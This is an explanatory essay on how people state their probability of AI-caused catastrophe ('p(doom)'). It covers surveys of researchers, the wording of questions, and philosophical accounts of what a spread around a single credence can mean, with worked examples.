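# Stating a Very Uncertain Probability of AI Catastrophe: Single Numbers, Ranges and Distributions

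## What a credence in AI catastrophe is and how people state one

In discussions of AI safety, "p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers began to warn about the risks in public. Most people who state a p(doom) give one number. Some also give a spread around it, for example "a normal distribution centred near 80%, and wide".

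It is not obvious what someone means by giving a wide normal distribution around 80%, though it may be more careful than giving 80% alone. A normal distribution, or bell curve, usually describes a quantity with many possible values, such as the height of adults. Doom either happens or doesn't, so the curve must range over something else, which the speaker has not specified. It is also unclear whether someone who answers "80%, wide" should act any differently from someone who answers "80%", or how wide a bell curve around 80% can be on a scale that stops at 100%. A simpler question comes first, which is what 80% means by itself and which event it refers to.

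### Credence, odds and frequency

The 80% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence stated as a single number is a point estimate.

A credence can be understood as the fair price of a bet. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, someone with a credence of 0.8 in the claim would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 80 cents. This is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Betting also shows why credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in doom and 0.4 in no doom would pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, that together pay exactly $1.

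Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they win, so the usual solution is to pay them first. A person with a credence of 0.8 in extinction by the end of 2035 could take $100 today and promise to repay $500 in January 2036 if extinction has not occurred. The expected repayment is 0.2 × $500, or $100, so the bet is fair if we ignore interest and the possibility that money is worth more to people who expect to have little time to spend it.

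A credence is a judgment of probability, not a measured frequency. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 3,000 has counted houses, but nobody has a record of how many civilisations survived building superintelligent machines. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), makes this point about AI researchers' estimates, which it describes as judgments about a risk without precedent. One can still check a person's credences in bulk by seeing whether about 80% of the claims they hold at 0.8 come true, but one cannot check a single credence this way.

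### Mean, median, standard deviation and density

Suppose five researchers put the probability of doom at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 20%. Four of the five answers are below the mean because the 80% answer pulls it up. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is about 30 percentage points.

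A distribution over five possible answers can be written as a list of probabilities, but a quantity that can take any value in a range needs a density, a curve whose height shows how concentrated the probability is at each point. Probabilities are areas under the curve. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1, its density is a flat line of height 2.5 over that range, so that the total area is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and the chance that it falls between 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.25. The mean and the median are both 0.8, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.12. "Normal, centred near 80%, wide" also describes a density, this one bell-shaped, and "wide" loosely describes its standard deviation. It is a second-order distribution because the quantity on the horizontal axis is itself a probability.

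### Which doom

An 80% credence in "doom" means little unless the person stating it also says what would happen, by when, and on what assumptions.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential ones, such as extinction or a permanent totalitarian regime, after which humanity never regains its full potential. Speakers differ in which kind of outcome they describe. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke of "literally everyone on the planet dying". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose much-repeated 10–25% is the chance that "something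 goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a disaster with survivors and a recovery.

The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In this report, "doom" means such an outcome caused by AI, unless a source defines it otherwise. This definition still leaves some room for disagreement about which futures count as doom. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be a bad one. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of the present kind were around. Paul Christiano, an alignment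 researcher, avoided the problem in 2023 by giving several probabilities, including about 50% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI and about 20% for an AI takeover, either of which could fairly be reported as his "p(doom)".

People who repeat a stated probability sometimes change its deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence and a few lines later gives its deadline as 2030. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it as "this decade". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If the risk fell evenly on every year, 10% by then would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030,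 so keeping the 10% but moving the deadline to 2030 more than doubles the risk claimed for that period.

A credence also depends on what it assumes. A person may mean the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence, or the overall chance, which allows for the possibility that nobody does. If their credence is 0.8 in the first sense, and they give a probability of 0.5 to superintelligence arriving before the deadline, their overall credence is 0.4 (taking doom without superintelligence as negligible). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how forecasts of a tightly defined event can vary with the assumed pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026, its panel forecast the chance of a catastrophe linked to AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. For the years to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it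 is rapid.

Estimates can also depend on assumptions about policy. Some are low because the forecaster expects governments to step in. The organisers of a public debate at Harvard added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question, and their audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one possible reason for such high answers. Another is that the audience was self-selected, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

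The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives some evidence that even AI researchers' probabilities depend on how the question is worded. It randomly assigned respondents different wordings of its extinction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, reports the results. Researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% when asked about "future AI advances" causing such a catastrophe, but 10% and 19.4% when asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. The gap between the means is larger than sampling noise would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Perhaps some respondents read the second question as asking what would happen if we could not control these systems, or perhaps naming a mechanism makes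 the outcome easier to picture.

### Vague events and uncertain probabilities

Someone who is unsure whether "doom" means extinction, which they think is 10% likely, or any permanent loss of control, which they think is 70% likely, might want to answer with a wide distribution that covers both.

The two figures are credences in different events, so the same person can hold both with complete confidence. A curve drawn from 10% to 70% would make that settled opinion look hesitant, and its middle, 40%, would be a credence in neither event. If a result in alignment research would narrow someone's range, they are uncertain about how probable the event is, but not if a definition would narrow it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5–50% in October 2026 and said that it depended on the definition of doom. His range was honest, but settling the definition would narrow it.

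The one exception is forecasting platforms, which, unlike conversations about p(doom), have a judge who will eventually rule on whether the event took place. If a question is loosely worded, a forecaster can be unsure how the judge will read it, and the vagueness becomes ordinary uncertainty about what the judge will do.

### The forms an answer takes

Lists of p(doom) figures put everyone in one column, which hides how different the answers are in kind.

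Some people state their credence as a single number. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, put his at 50% in October 2026, assuming someone creates superintelligence.

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound. It rules out 5% but is compatible with both 11% and 95%, so recording it as "10%" misstates it. Soares gave a bound in words when he told Scripps News that everyone dying was "the most likely outcome". This puts his credence above 50% if the only alternative is that not everyone dies, but it could be lower if he was dividing the future into several scenarios.

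Intervals are harder to read. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, answered "10–90%" in 2023. Lists give the same range for Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the funder Open Philanthropy, but his sentence of August 2022 was about other people: he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, in a scenario where transformative AI arrives soon. So one "10–90%" may report a person's own state of mind and another may mark out which opinions that person finds reasonable. (Some philosophers would take the range at face value, as a set of probabilities with no weights on its members.)

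In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) elicited something close to a full distribution. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and asked each for a best estimate, plus a lower and an upper bound such that it was 90% confident "the probability lies between them". The median estimate was 10%. Settings that made the models reason for longer barely changed the estimate but raised the upper bound, by 2.7 percentage points at the maximum setting compared with medium. Kauk warns that model outputs are not beliefs, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the 10% probably partly reflects published figures. The form of the question is still useful, because an estimate with a 90% interval is nearly the same kind of statement as "centred near 80%, and wide", but it also specifies how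 wide.

Some people decline to give a figure. In September 2026 Christiano, who had been much more specific three years earlier, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such estimates in general. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she likens claims that are not to religious arguments. People also disagree about whether single numbers are worth asking for. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but still called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

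### Where 80% stands

Among AI researchers at large, 80% is a rare answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version of the 2023 survey in 2025. Of the 1,321 researchers who answered the "future AI advances" question, half gave 5% or less. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, for the same reason as in the example of the five researchers. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%, so 80% is among the highest 5% of answers.

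A newer survey round shifted the middle of the answers, but not by enough to change this. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, with 26% of respondents at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes what is apparently the same survey and reports that a quarter of the answers are at 1% or below and the highest are at 100%.

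| Group | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Doom, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Doom, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

People who work on the problem full time give higher probabilities. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and 9 of 59 respondents gave 70% or more. The question did not name AI as the cause, so these figures also cover other causes of the same outcome. Among well-known people, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 70–80%, the computer scientist David Duvenaud gives 85%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives over 95%. Forecasters with strong track records have given far lower estimates. Grace and colleagues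 cite a 2022 study in which these "superforecasters" gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and AI experts gave 3%, though extinction is a narrower event than doom.

None of this shows that 80% is wrong. People who already fear the outcome are more likely to work on AI safety, which raises that group's estimates. Only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that the organisers suspect the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. The preprint on the 2023 survey also notes that the respondents are experts in AI but not, as far as anyone knows, in forecasting.

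The spread of answers in these surveys is a poor guide to how wide "80%, and wide" is. The 2023 answers have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which measures how much the researchers differ from one another. It would be the same if all 1,321 of them were completely sure of their own number. Someone who puts a bell curve around their own 80% is describing one person's uncertainty. The surveys asked each researcher for a single figure, so they contain nothing to compare with that curve.

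## What the distribution could be a distribution over

The horizontal axis of a bell curve around 80% shows the inner probability, written p. Under the averaging rule, a person's credence in a single event equals the mean of their second-order distribution, so someone who gives half their weight to p = 0.6 and half to p = 1 has a credence in doom of 0.8. Whether the rule holds depends on what p is. There are at least six candidates for p, and they differ in whether they exist for AI doom and in what someone would have to find out to narrow the curve.

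### An objective chance, as with a biased coin

The easiest case is a coin of unknown bias. Let p be the fraction of heads in a very long run of tosses. Someone starts out treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then sees three heads in a row. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each value of p by p³, the probability of three heads at that value. After rescaling to make the area 1, the new density is 4p³, which climbs from zero at p = 0 to its peak at p = 1. Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.16. "80%, and wide" describes this person's view of the next toss very well, and more tosses would narrow the curve.

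The curve describes a person's uncertainty about the bias, which is a property of the coin. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, makes the same distinction with a loaded die, whose six long-run frequencies are facts about the die. Someone who knew all six frequencies still would not know how the tenth roll will land. They would know only how confident to be in each face, provided that it is an ordinary roll and nobody is controlling the result.

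Doom is not a repeatable event, so it has no long-run frequency. Some philosophers think that single events can still have chances, as a particular radium atom has a chance of decaying this year, and parts of the path to doom may be chancy in the same way. But chances change as events unfold, so the speaker would have to mean the chance as of some date. And if the world is deterministic, the chance is already 0 or 1, so a distribution over it would have all its weight at those two values and could not be a bell curve around 80%.

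The coin also doesn't show that chances must exist, because it can be analyzed using only personal credences. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, credits this analysis to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the tosses makes no difference to someone, so that two heads and then a tail is as probable to them as a tail and then two heads, their credences about an endless series of tosses match those of a person averaging over an unknown bias. "The unknown chance" is then a convenient way to describe the series. Doom has no such series, so the phrase can't be explained this way when applied to doom.

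### The probability that each model of the world implies

In an example from an online discussion of p(doom), a woman called Harriet cannot decide between three models of the world. On one of them, AI improves itself rapidly and without limit, nobody can stop it, and doom is almost certain. On another, development is slow enough for smaller accidents to prompt safeguards, and doom has a probability of 1%. On the last, current AI is mostly hype, human-level machines are a century away, and the probability is about one in a trillion. Harriet gives the models 5%, 70% and 25%. Her credence in doom is

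0.05 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.000000000001 ≈ 0.057, or 5.7%.

Nearly nine-tenths of that figure comes from the model she thinks least likely. None of her models implies a probability close to 5.7%. The median of her distribution is 1% and its spread is 0.22.

Harriet needs to remember the models as well as the 5.7% total to work out how new evidence should change it. If someone proved that rapid self-improvement is impossible, she would drop the first model and scale up the other two, which would lower her total to about 0.7%. If she read that dangerous pathogens are badly guarded, she would mostly revise the middle model, because a runaway superintelligence would not need those pathogens and an overhyped chatbot could not exploit the poor security. Doubling the risk in the middle model from 1% to 2% would raise her total only to 6.4%.

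The 1% is Harriet's own credence in doom if the middle model is right, so p need not be an objective chance here. She needs only a list of mutually exclusive models that together cover everything she thinks possible, and evidence about which model is right will narrow her curve. This makes it the most natural reading of a wide p(doom), although she has to choose the list.

### One's own credence after more evidence or thought

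The forum post *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties* describes the writer's uncertainty as a bell curve over probability estimates and suggests that the curve predicts how far the writer will change their mind as they learn more. On this reading, the distribution is over the writer's future credences. Kyburg describes the same idea. He might be almost certain that a coin's probability of heads is a half, but only 50% confident in his estimate that a woman in a blue suit has a 0.8 probability of choosing a blue tie, because new evidence could easily change that estimate.

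The expected value of a person's future credence must equal their present credence. Suppose someone whose credence in doom is 0.8 is waiting for the result of a safety test. They think the test has a 0.2 probability of being passed, and a pass would lower their credence to 0.4. A failure must then raise it to 0.9, because the probabilities of doom after a pass (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) and doom after a failure (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) must add up to 0.8. Someone who expected their credence to average 0.85 after the test would already have grounds for 0.85. If they stayed at 0.8, they would be willing to sell a ticket paying $1 in the event of doom for 80 cents, even though they expected to value it at 85 cents after the test.

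The rule still lets people predict the direction of the change. The person waiting for the test will probably become more worried, since a failure is four times as likely as a pass. The rule only requires that the likely small rise balance the unlikely large fall.

It also assumes that people will respond sensibly to what they learn. Someone who expects to worry less after taking a well-paid job at an AI company can foresee a lower credence without adopting it now. "More thought" is a harder case than more evidence, because the mathematics describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know. People haven't, so the balance is still a sensible aim for them, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

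Extinction is an odder exception. After the deadline, everyone still alive will be certain that extinction did not happen, so their average credence will be 0, whatever people's credence is today. The rule therefore applies only to evidence that arrives before the outcome.

Someone who gives a distribution over their future credences also needs to say how much new evidence they have in mind. A weekend of reading might move them from 0.8 to anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85, ten years of research might move them almost anywhere, and learning the outcome would move them to 0 or 1. So a wide distribution may mean that the person is easily swayed or that they are imagining a very long inquiry.

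### The credence one's evidence supports

People can also doubt whether they have weighed today's evidence properly. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, distinguishes the credence a person has from the credence their present evidence supports, and argues that a rational person can be unsure about the second. In one of his models, someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and knows that their evidence supports either 0.7 or 0.6. They divide their belief between four possibilities:

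| | Evidence supports 0.7 | Evidence supports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Claim is false | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The top row adds up to 0.7, their credence in the claim. The columns add up to 0.75 and 0.25, so the mean of the credences their evidence might support is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675, and the averaging rule fails by a small margin. Dorst argues that this is not a mistake. One could restore the rule by requiring anyone who learns that their evidence supports exactly 0.7 to then have a credence of 0.7, but he shows that this requirement leaves almost no room for doubt about what one's evidence supports.

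Such doubt is reasonable about AI catastrophe, because AI safety leaders who have read much the same arguments give very different estimates, and any of them might doubt that they have weighed those arguments correctly. But this reading requires a fact about which credence the evidence supports. Dorst assumes for simplicity that there is exactly one such credence. Savage, as Kyburg describes his view, thought that no rule of rationality could compel two people with the same information to agree. If Savage was right, the evidence doesn't single out a correct credence, so there is nothing for this distribution to be over.

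### Noise in reading one's own belief

Even a person's actual credence may not be obvious to them. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a disposition to act, and people can be wrong about their dispositions. Her main example is implicit bias, where people who sincerely deny holding racist beliefs still choose between otherwise equal CVs based on the race they associate with the name. Someone could likewise say their probability of doom is 80% but take risks as if it were 30%.

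Many probabilists have held that a rational person must know their own credences, since a bookmaker could otherwise guarantee them a loss. Roush replies that a person's credence is an ordinary fact, like how a coin hidden under a cup has landed. Someone who bets wrongly on their own credence loses because they are ignorant of that fact, and this doesn't make them irrational. On her account, the mean of a person's distribution over their own credence can differ from the credence they have.

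Every stated p(doom) must contain some noise of this kind. Savage admitted that he could determine his own probability for a Democrat winning the next presidential election "only roughly", and superintelligence is less familiar than elections. But this spread reflects speakers' uncertainty about their own probability. They could narrow it by observing their own decisions, while a breakthrough in alignment would not change it.

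### Other people's estimates

The curve might instead show what a randomly chosen expert would answer. That quantity certainly exists, and surveys measure it.

As Kyburg points out, one person's probability for another person's probability involves two people's beliefs, so it isn't paradoxical. The two beliefs also need not be related. Someone can know exactly how the answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers are distributed and still put the probability of catastrophe at 80%. The survey's mean, 16.2%, would become their credence only if they chose to defer to a respondent picked at random. People who think that one camp of experts understands AI correctly, but don't know which, are in Harriet's position, with the camps as their models.

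### Savage's endless hierarchy

Savage wanted a way to express how people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and give up the unsure ones when their opinions conflict. He considered second-order probabilities and rejected them for two reasons. The statistician Max Woodbury had pointed out to him that one can always take the mean of the second-order distribution, which gives a single probability that can be used in place of the distribution. Savage also saw no place to stop, because if being unsure of 80% calls for a distribution, then being unsure of that distribution's centre and width calls for a distribution over distributions, and so on.

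*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) turns the second objection into a dilemma. If the hierarchy ends in a distribution with exact weights, someone has to explain why those weights are certain when the probabilities below them were not. If the weights are themselves indeterminate, the final answer is a range, and the speaker could have started with a range.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, reply that infinitely many levels can still produce a definite number. For example, suppose the probability of doom is 0.9 if some claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, the probability of that claim depends on a second claim in the same way, and so on. Each step halves the influence of the claims further up. After ten steps, the probability of doom is 0.800 if the last claim is certainly true and 0.799 if it is certainly false. With infinitely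 many steps, it is exactly 0.8. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2013), in *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities*, show that such a hierarchy is consistent by modelling one with machines that make coins.

This answers the objection that an endless hierarchy would leave the original probability undefined, but not Savage's complaint that such a hierarchy is hard to interpret and unrealistic. It also doesn't explain where the 0.9 and the 0.4 came from.

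A simpler reply is that the hierarchy need not start. Harriet's 5% is an ordinary credence in a claim about how AI works. She may feel unsure of it, but a distribution over it makes sense only if she is unsure of some further fact. A commenter on *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties* gives the example of an opinion taken from an expert who has a 10% chance of being a charlatan. If Harriet got her 5% that way, she can divide her model into two cases, one where the expert is genuine and one where the expert is a charlatan. She stops adding levels when she can't name another fact she is unsure of. Any remaining hesitation means either that she can't read her own belief precisely or that she has no exact credence to report.

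### Pearl's contingencies

*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, develops this reply into a general account. Pearl starts from the problem that once an event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is 1 or 0, so no observation could confirm that it used to be 80%. This makes it hard to see what someone who is unsure of a probability could be unsure about. Following de Finetti, Pearl answers that they are unsure about other events. A credence is uncertain when the person who holds it can name reasonably likely contingencies that would change it substantially.

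Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one that a crooked gambler minted. Both get a credence of 0.5 for heads. But the gambler's coin has a 10% chance of having a 0.6 probability of heads and a 10% chance of having a 0.4 probability, which gives the probability of heads a spread of about 0.045. The ordinary coin has no contingencies worth listing, so its spread is close to zero.

In a second example, a football team's probability of winning starts at 0.4 and gains 0.1 if the star player escapes suspension, 0.1 if the pitch is dry and 0.1 if the players are promised a bonus. A fan gives these three conditions probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, so the fan's credence in a win is 0.53, with a spread of 0.078. Then a member of the disciplinary committee says that the star will play, and the forecast changes to rain. The credence rises to about 0.56 and the spread falls to 0.063. The fan never had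 to supply a second-order distribution, because it follows from the fan's beliefs about the suspension, the weather and the bonus.

Pearl concludes that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to an ordinary model of causes and outcomes. Kyburg takes a similar view. For a die that may be loaded, he argues that one joint distribution over the possible loadings and results does everything that two levels of probability would. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) formalizes the idea for programming languages, treating a higher-order probability as a conditional expectation computed from the original model.

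This account differs from the reading on which p is a future credence. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, and the doctor could refine that estimate by asking questions. If the patient refuses to answer any, the doctor's credence won't change. Pearl maintains that the doctor is no surer of the 10% than if the patient would answer, because the possible explanations of the symptoms are just as varied. The same could be true of AI catastrophe if a company holds the decisive facts and will never publish them.

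The weakness of this approach is that the spread depends on which contingencies are listed. De Finetti himself warned that the choice of list can produce any spread without changing the credence. Suppose a hidden bell rings if a coin lands heads and stays silent otherwise. If the bell counts as a contingency, the probability of heads is 1 when it rings and 0 when it doesn't, but learning that the bell exists makes nobody less sure of the probability for an ordinary coin. Pearl therefore excludes the consequences of the event. He also excludes causes that are too detailed for normal conversation, such as the exact speed and spin of the toss.

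These restrictions work well for coins because everyone agrees on what is normal to ask about a coin, but there is no such agreement about AI. The goals a future system acquires in training might be like the loading of a coin, which someone could discover in advance, or like the spin of a toss, which nobody will measure in time. A researcher who studies the insides of neural networks may well put those goals on the list when a policy analyst would not. Even if the two give catastrophe the same probability, for much the same reasons, they could report very different spreads.

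### One credence, many splits

An example with urns shows how freely one can choose what the distribution is over. Someone picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it, and a red ball means disaster. A fair coin might decide between an urn with 9.9% red balls and one with 10.1%, or between urns with 19% and 1%. Or there might be a one in ten chance of an urn with 99.1% red balls, and otherwise an urn with 0.1%. The overall risk is 10% in all three cases, but the standard deviation of the chosen urn's risk is 0.001 in the first, 0.09 in the second and 0.30 in the third.

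Only one of these descriptions is correct for a real urn, but a person can often truthfully give all of them for doom by changing which unknown plays the part of the urn. Someone who puts doom at 10% may think that the result of the next election would barely change that number (to 9.9% or 10.1%), that an effective treaty would change it a lot (1% with it, 19% without), and that the difficulty of alignment very nearly decides the outcome. These beliefs are compatible, so a spread means little unless the speaker says which unknown it is over.

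### Three people at 80%

To compare people by their spreads, then, one has to fix p. Let it be the probability of doom given all the facts that hold today, including those nobody knows. Three people have the same credence and different distributions:

| Person | Distribution of p | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | certain that p = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | half on 0.6, half on 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 80% on 1, 20% on 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

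A thinks the future is open and the risk is exactly 80%, like the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 80 of every 100 balls are red. B might be unsure whether aligning a superintelligence is merely difficult, which would leave a 60% risk, or impossible. C thinks the outcome is already settled but does not know what it is.

Savage describes someone like C. A person can be sure that the probability of heads is a half and also be convinced that the penny is a trick one that always lands the same way, as long as they have no idea which way. C has the widest distribution of the three but is no vaguer than A. Each would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if doom occurs.

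## Why a distribution reduces to one number for a single event

A, B and C would all pay 80 cents for the ticket because the averaging rule gives each of them a credence of 0.8. The rule has a short proof, which shows what someone must deny to reject it.

### The proof

Suppose there is an inner probability p, and a person has a distribution over its possible values, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose also that the person defers to p, meaning that, assuming p is 0.6, their credence in doom should be 0.6, and likewise for every other value.

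The rest is ordinary probability theory. B thinks that p is either 0.6 or 1, so B's credence in doom is the credence in "p is 0.6 and doom happens" plus the credence in "p is 1 and doom happens". Each of these equals the weight on that value of p multiplied by the credence in doom given that value. Deference makes the credence given the value equal to the value itself, so the sum is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

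If p can take any value in a range, with density f(x), an integral replaces the sum:

P(doom) = ∫ x f(x) dx, from 0 to 1.

The probability of a single event is the mean of the distribution over its probability p. For a flat density of height 2.5 between 0.6 and 1, the mean is 1.25 × (1² − 0.6²) = 0.8. The spread of the distribution doesn't change this number, but it does matter for several events that depend on the same p, such as repeated tosses of one coin.

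Someone who uses a different number can be made to lose money whatever happens, as an urn game shows. A fair coin decides between an urn in which 60 of every 100 balls are red and an urn with only red balls, and a player draws one ball. In 1,000 rounds, each urn comes up about 500 times, so about 300 + 500 = 800 balls are red. Suppose the player accepts this but values a ticket that pays $1 for a red ball at 70 cents. They should also pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 only for a red ball from the mixed urn, and 50 cents for the same ticket on the all-red urn. A bookmaker can sell them this pair for 80 cents and buy the plain ticket from them for 70 cents. The payouts cancel whichever ball is drawn, so the player loses 10 cents. If the player values the plain ticket at 90 cents, the bookmaker makes the opposite trades.

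Nobody could settle tickets on doom this way, and perhaps nobody will ever learn what p was. But even without betting, a person can make the player's mistake of putting two prices on the same thing. Harriet would make it if she reported the median of her distribution, 1%, as her credence. That would price a ticket that pays $1 if doom occurs at 1 cent, while by her own weights it is worth 5.7 cents.

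### When to defer to p

The proof depends on the assumption of deference. Someone who knows that 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and knows nothing else about the draw, has no reason for any credence in red other than 0.6. They would have a reason if they had glimpsed the ball. For Harriet, deference is true by definition, because the 1% attached to her middle model is her credence in doom if that model is right.

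The averaging rule fails if p is the answer of a randomly chosen expert, because nobody has to believe that expert. The rule therefore doesn't justify averaging every set of numbers that people call probabilities.

The rule of deference can fail even for the credence that one's evidence supports, as in Dorst's example with 0.7 and 0.6. This is the hard case because no other credence seems to deserve deference more. It sounds absurd to think that the evidence supports 0.6 and hold a different credence.

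### Being unsure what the evidence supports

Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* that people should usually be unsure what credence their evidence supports. Some of what people think they know is false, so they can be wrong about what their evidence is. They also can't be certain how much their evidence supports a theory, because nobody knows exactly how to weigh simplicity against fit with the data.

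Hedden and Dorst give the example of Roger, who has wood shavings on his office floor. The shavings may be strong evidence that he carves wood there, or weaker evidence if they could have come in on his boots. Hedden and Dorst compare this to a coin that may be biased towards heads. Learning that it is biased should make someone more confident of heads, and seeing heads should make them more confident that it is biased. Likewise, learning that the shavings are strong evidence should make someone more confident that Roger carves wood in his office, and seeing him do it should make them more confident that the shavings were strong evidence.

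Dorst also argues from disagreement. Two equally good judges hear the same case and have no other way to learn the truth. If one were certain what credence in the defendant's liability the evidence supports, she could ignore the news that her colleague had reached a lower figure, because it could only mean that the colleague had made a mistake. Most people think she should take the news seriously, and if they are right, she can't have been certain.

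The comparison with the coin is imperfect because learning what one's evidence supports can change what it supports. The discovery becomes part of the evidence, whereas learning a coin's bias leaves the bias unchanged.

Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, has a small model of this. Someone comes across an argument in public debate and wonders whether it is a good one. Good arguments usually look good, but so do many of the bad ones, because people tend not to repeat arguments that look bad. In the model, if the argument is good, the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that it is good. If it is bad, the evidence still supports 0.4. Suppose that it is in fact good, and that the reader has the credence of 0.8 that the evidence supports. The reader then gives a weight of 0.8 to the evidence supporting 0.8 and 0.2 to it supporting 0.4, so the mean is

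0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The averaging rule would therefore lower a credence that was already right. It fails here because the reader should not defer to the value the evidence supports. If they learned that the evidence supports 0.8, they could infer that the argument is good, because a bad one would have led to 0.4. Their credence should then go to 1. If they learned that the evidence supports 0.4, their credence should go to 0. Averaging 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the correct credence.

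The gap between the credence someone should have and the mean of the credences their evidence might support can be larger. In an example based on one by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a clock without numerals has a single hand, set at random to one of the twelve hours. A glance shows the hand's position only to within an hour either way. If it points to 2, the glance leaves 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, so the evidence supports a credence of 2/3 that the hour is odd. If it points to 1 or 3, the evidence supports only 1/3. Someone looking at a hand on 2 should then have a credence of 2/3 in "odd", while the mean of the three possible credences is 4/9.

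This person thinks that the hour is probably odd and that their evidence probably supports the opposite conclusion. Dorst suspects something has gone wrong here. He has defended a principle he calls Trust, which is weaker than the averaging rule. It says that someone who learns that the evidence supports a credence of at least, say, 0.7 should have a credence of at least 0.7. Trust permits the gap between 0.8 and 0.72 in the argument case but rules out the clock case.

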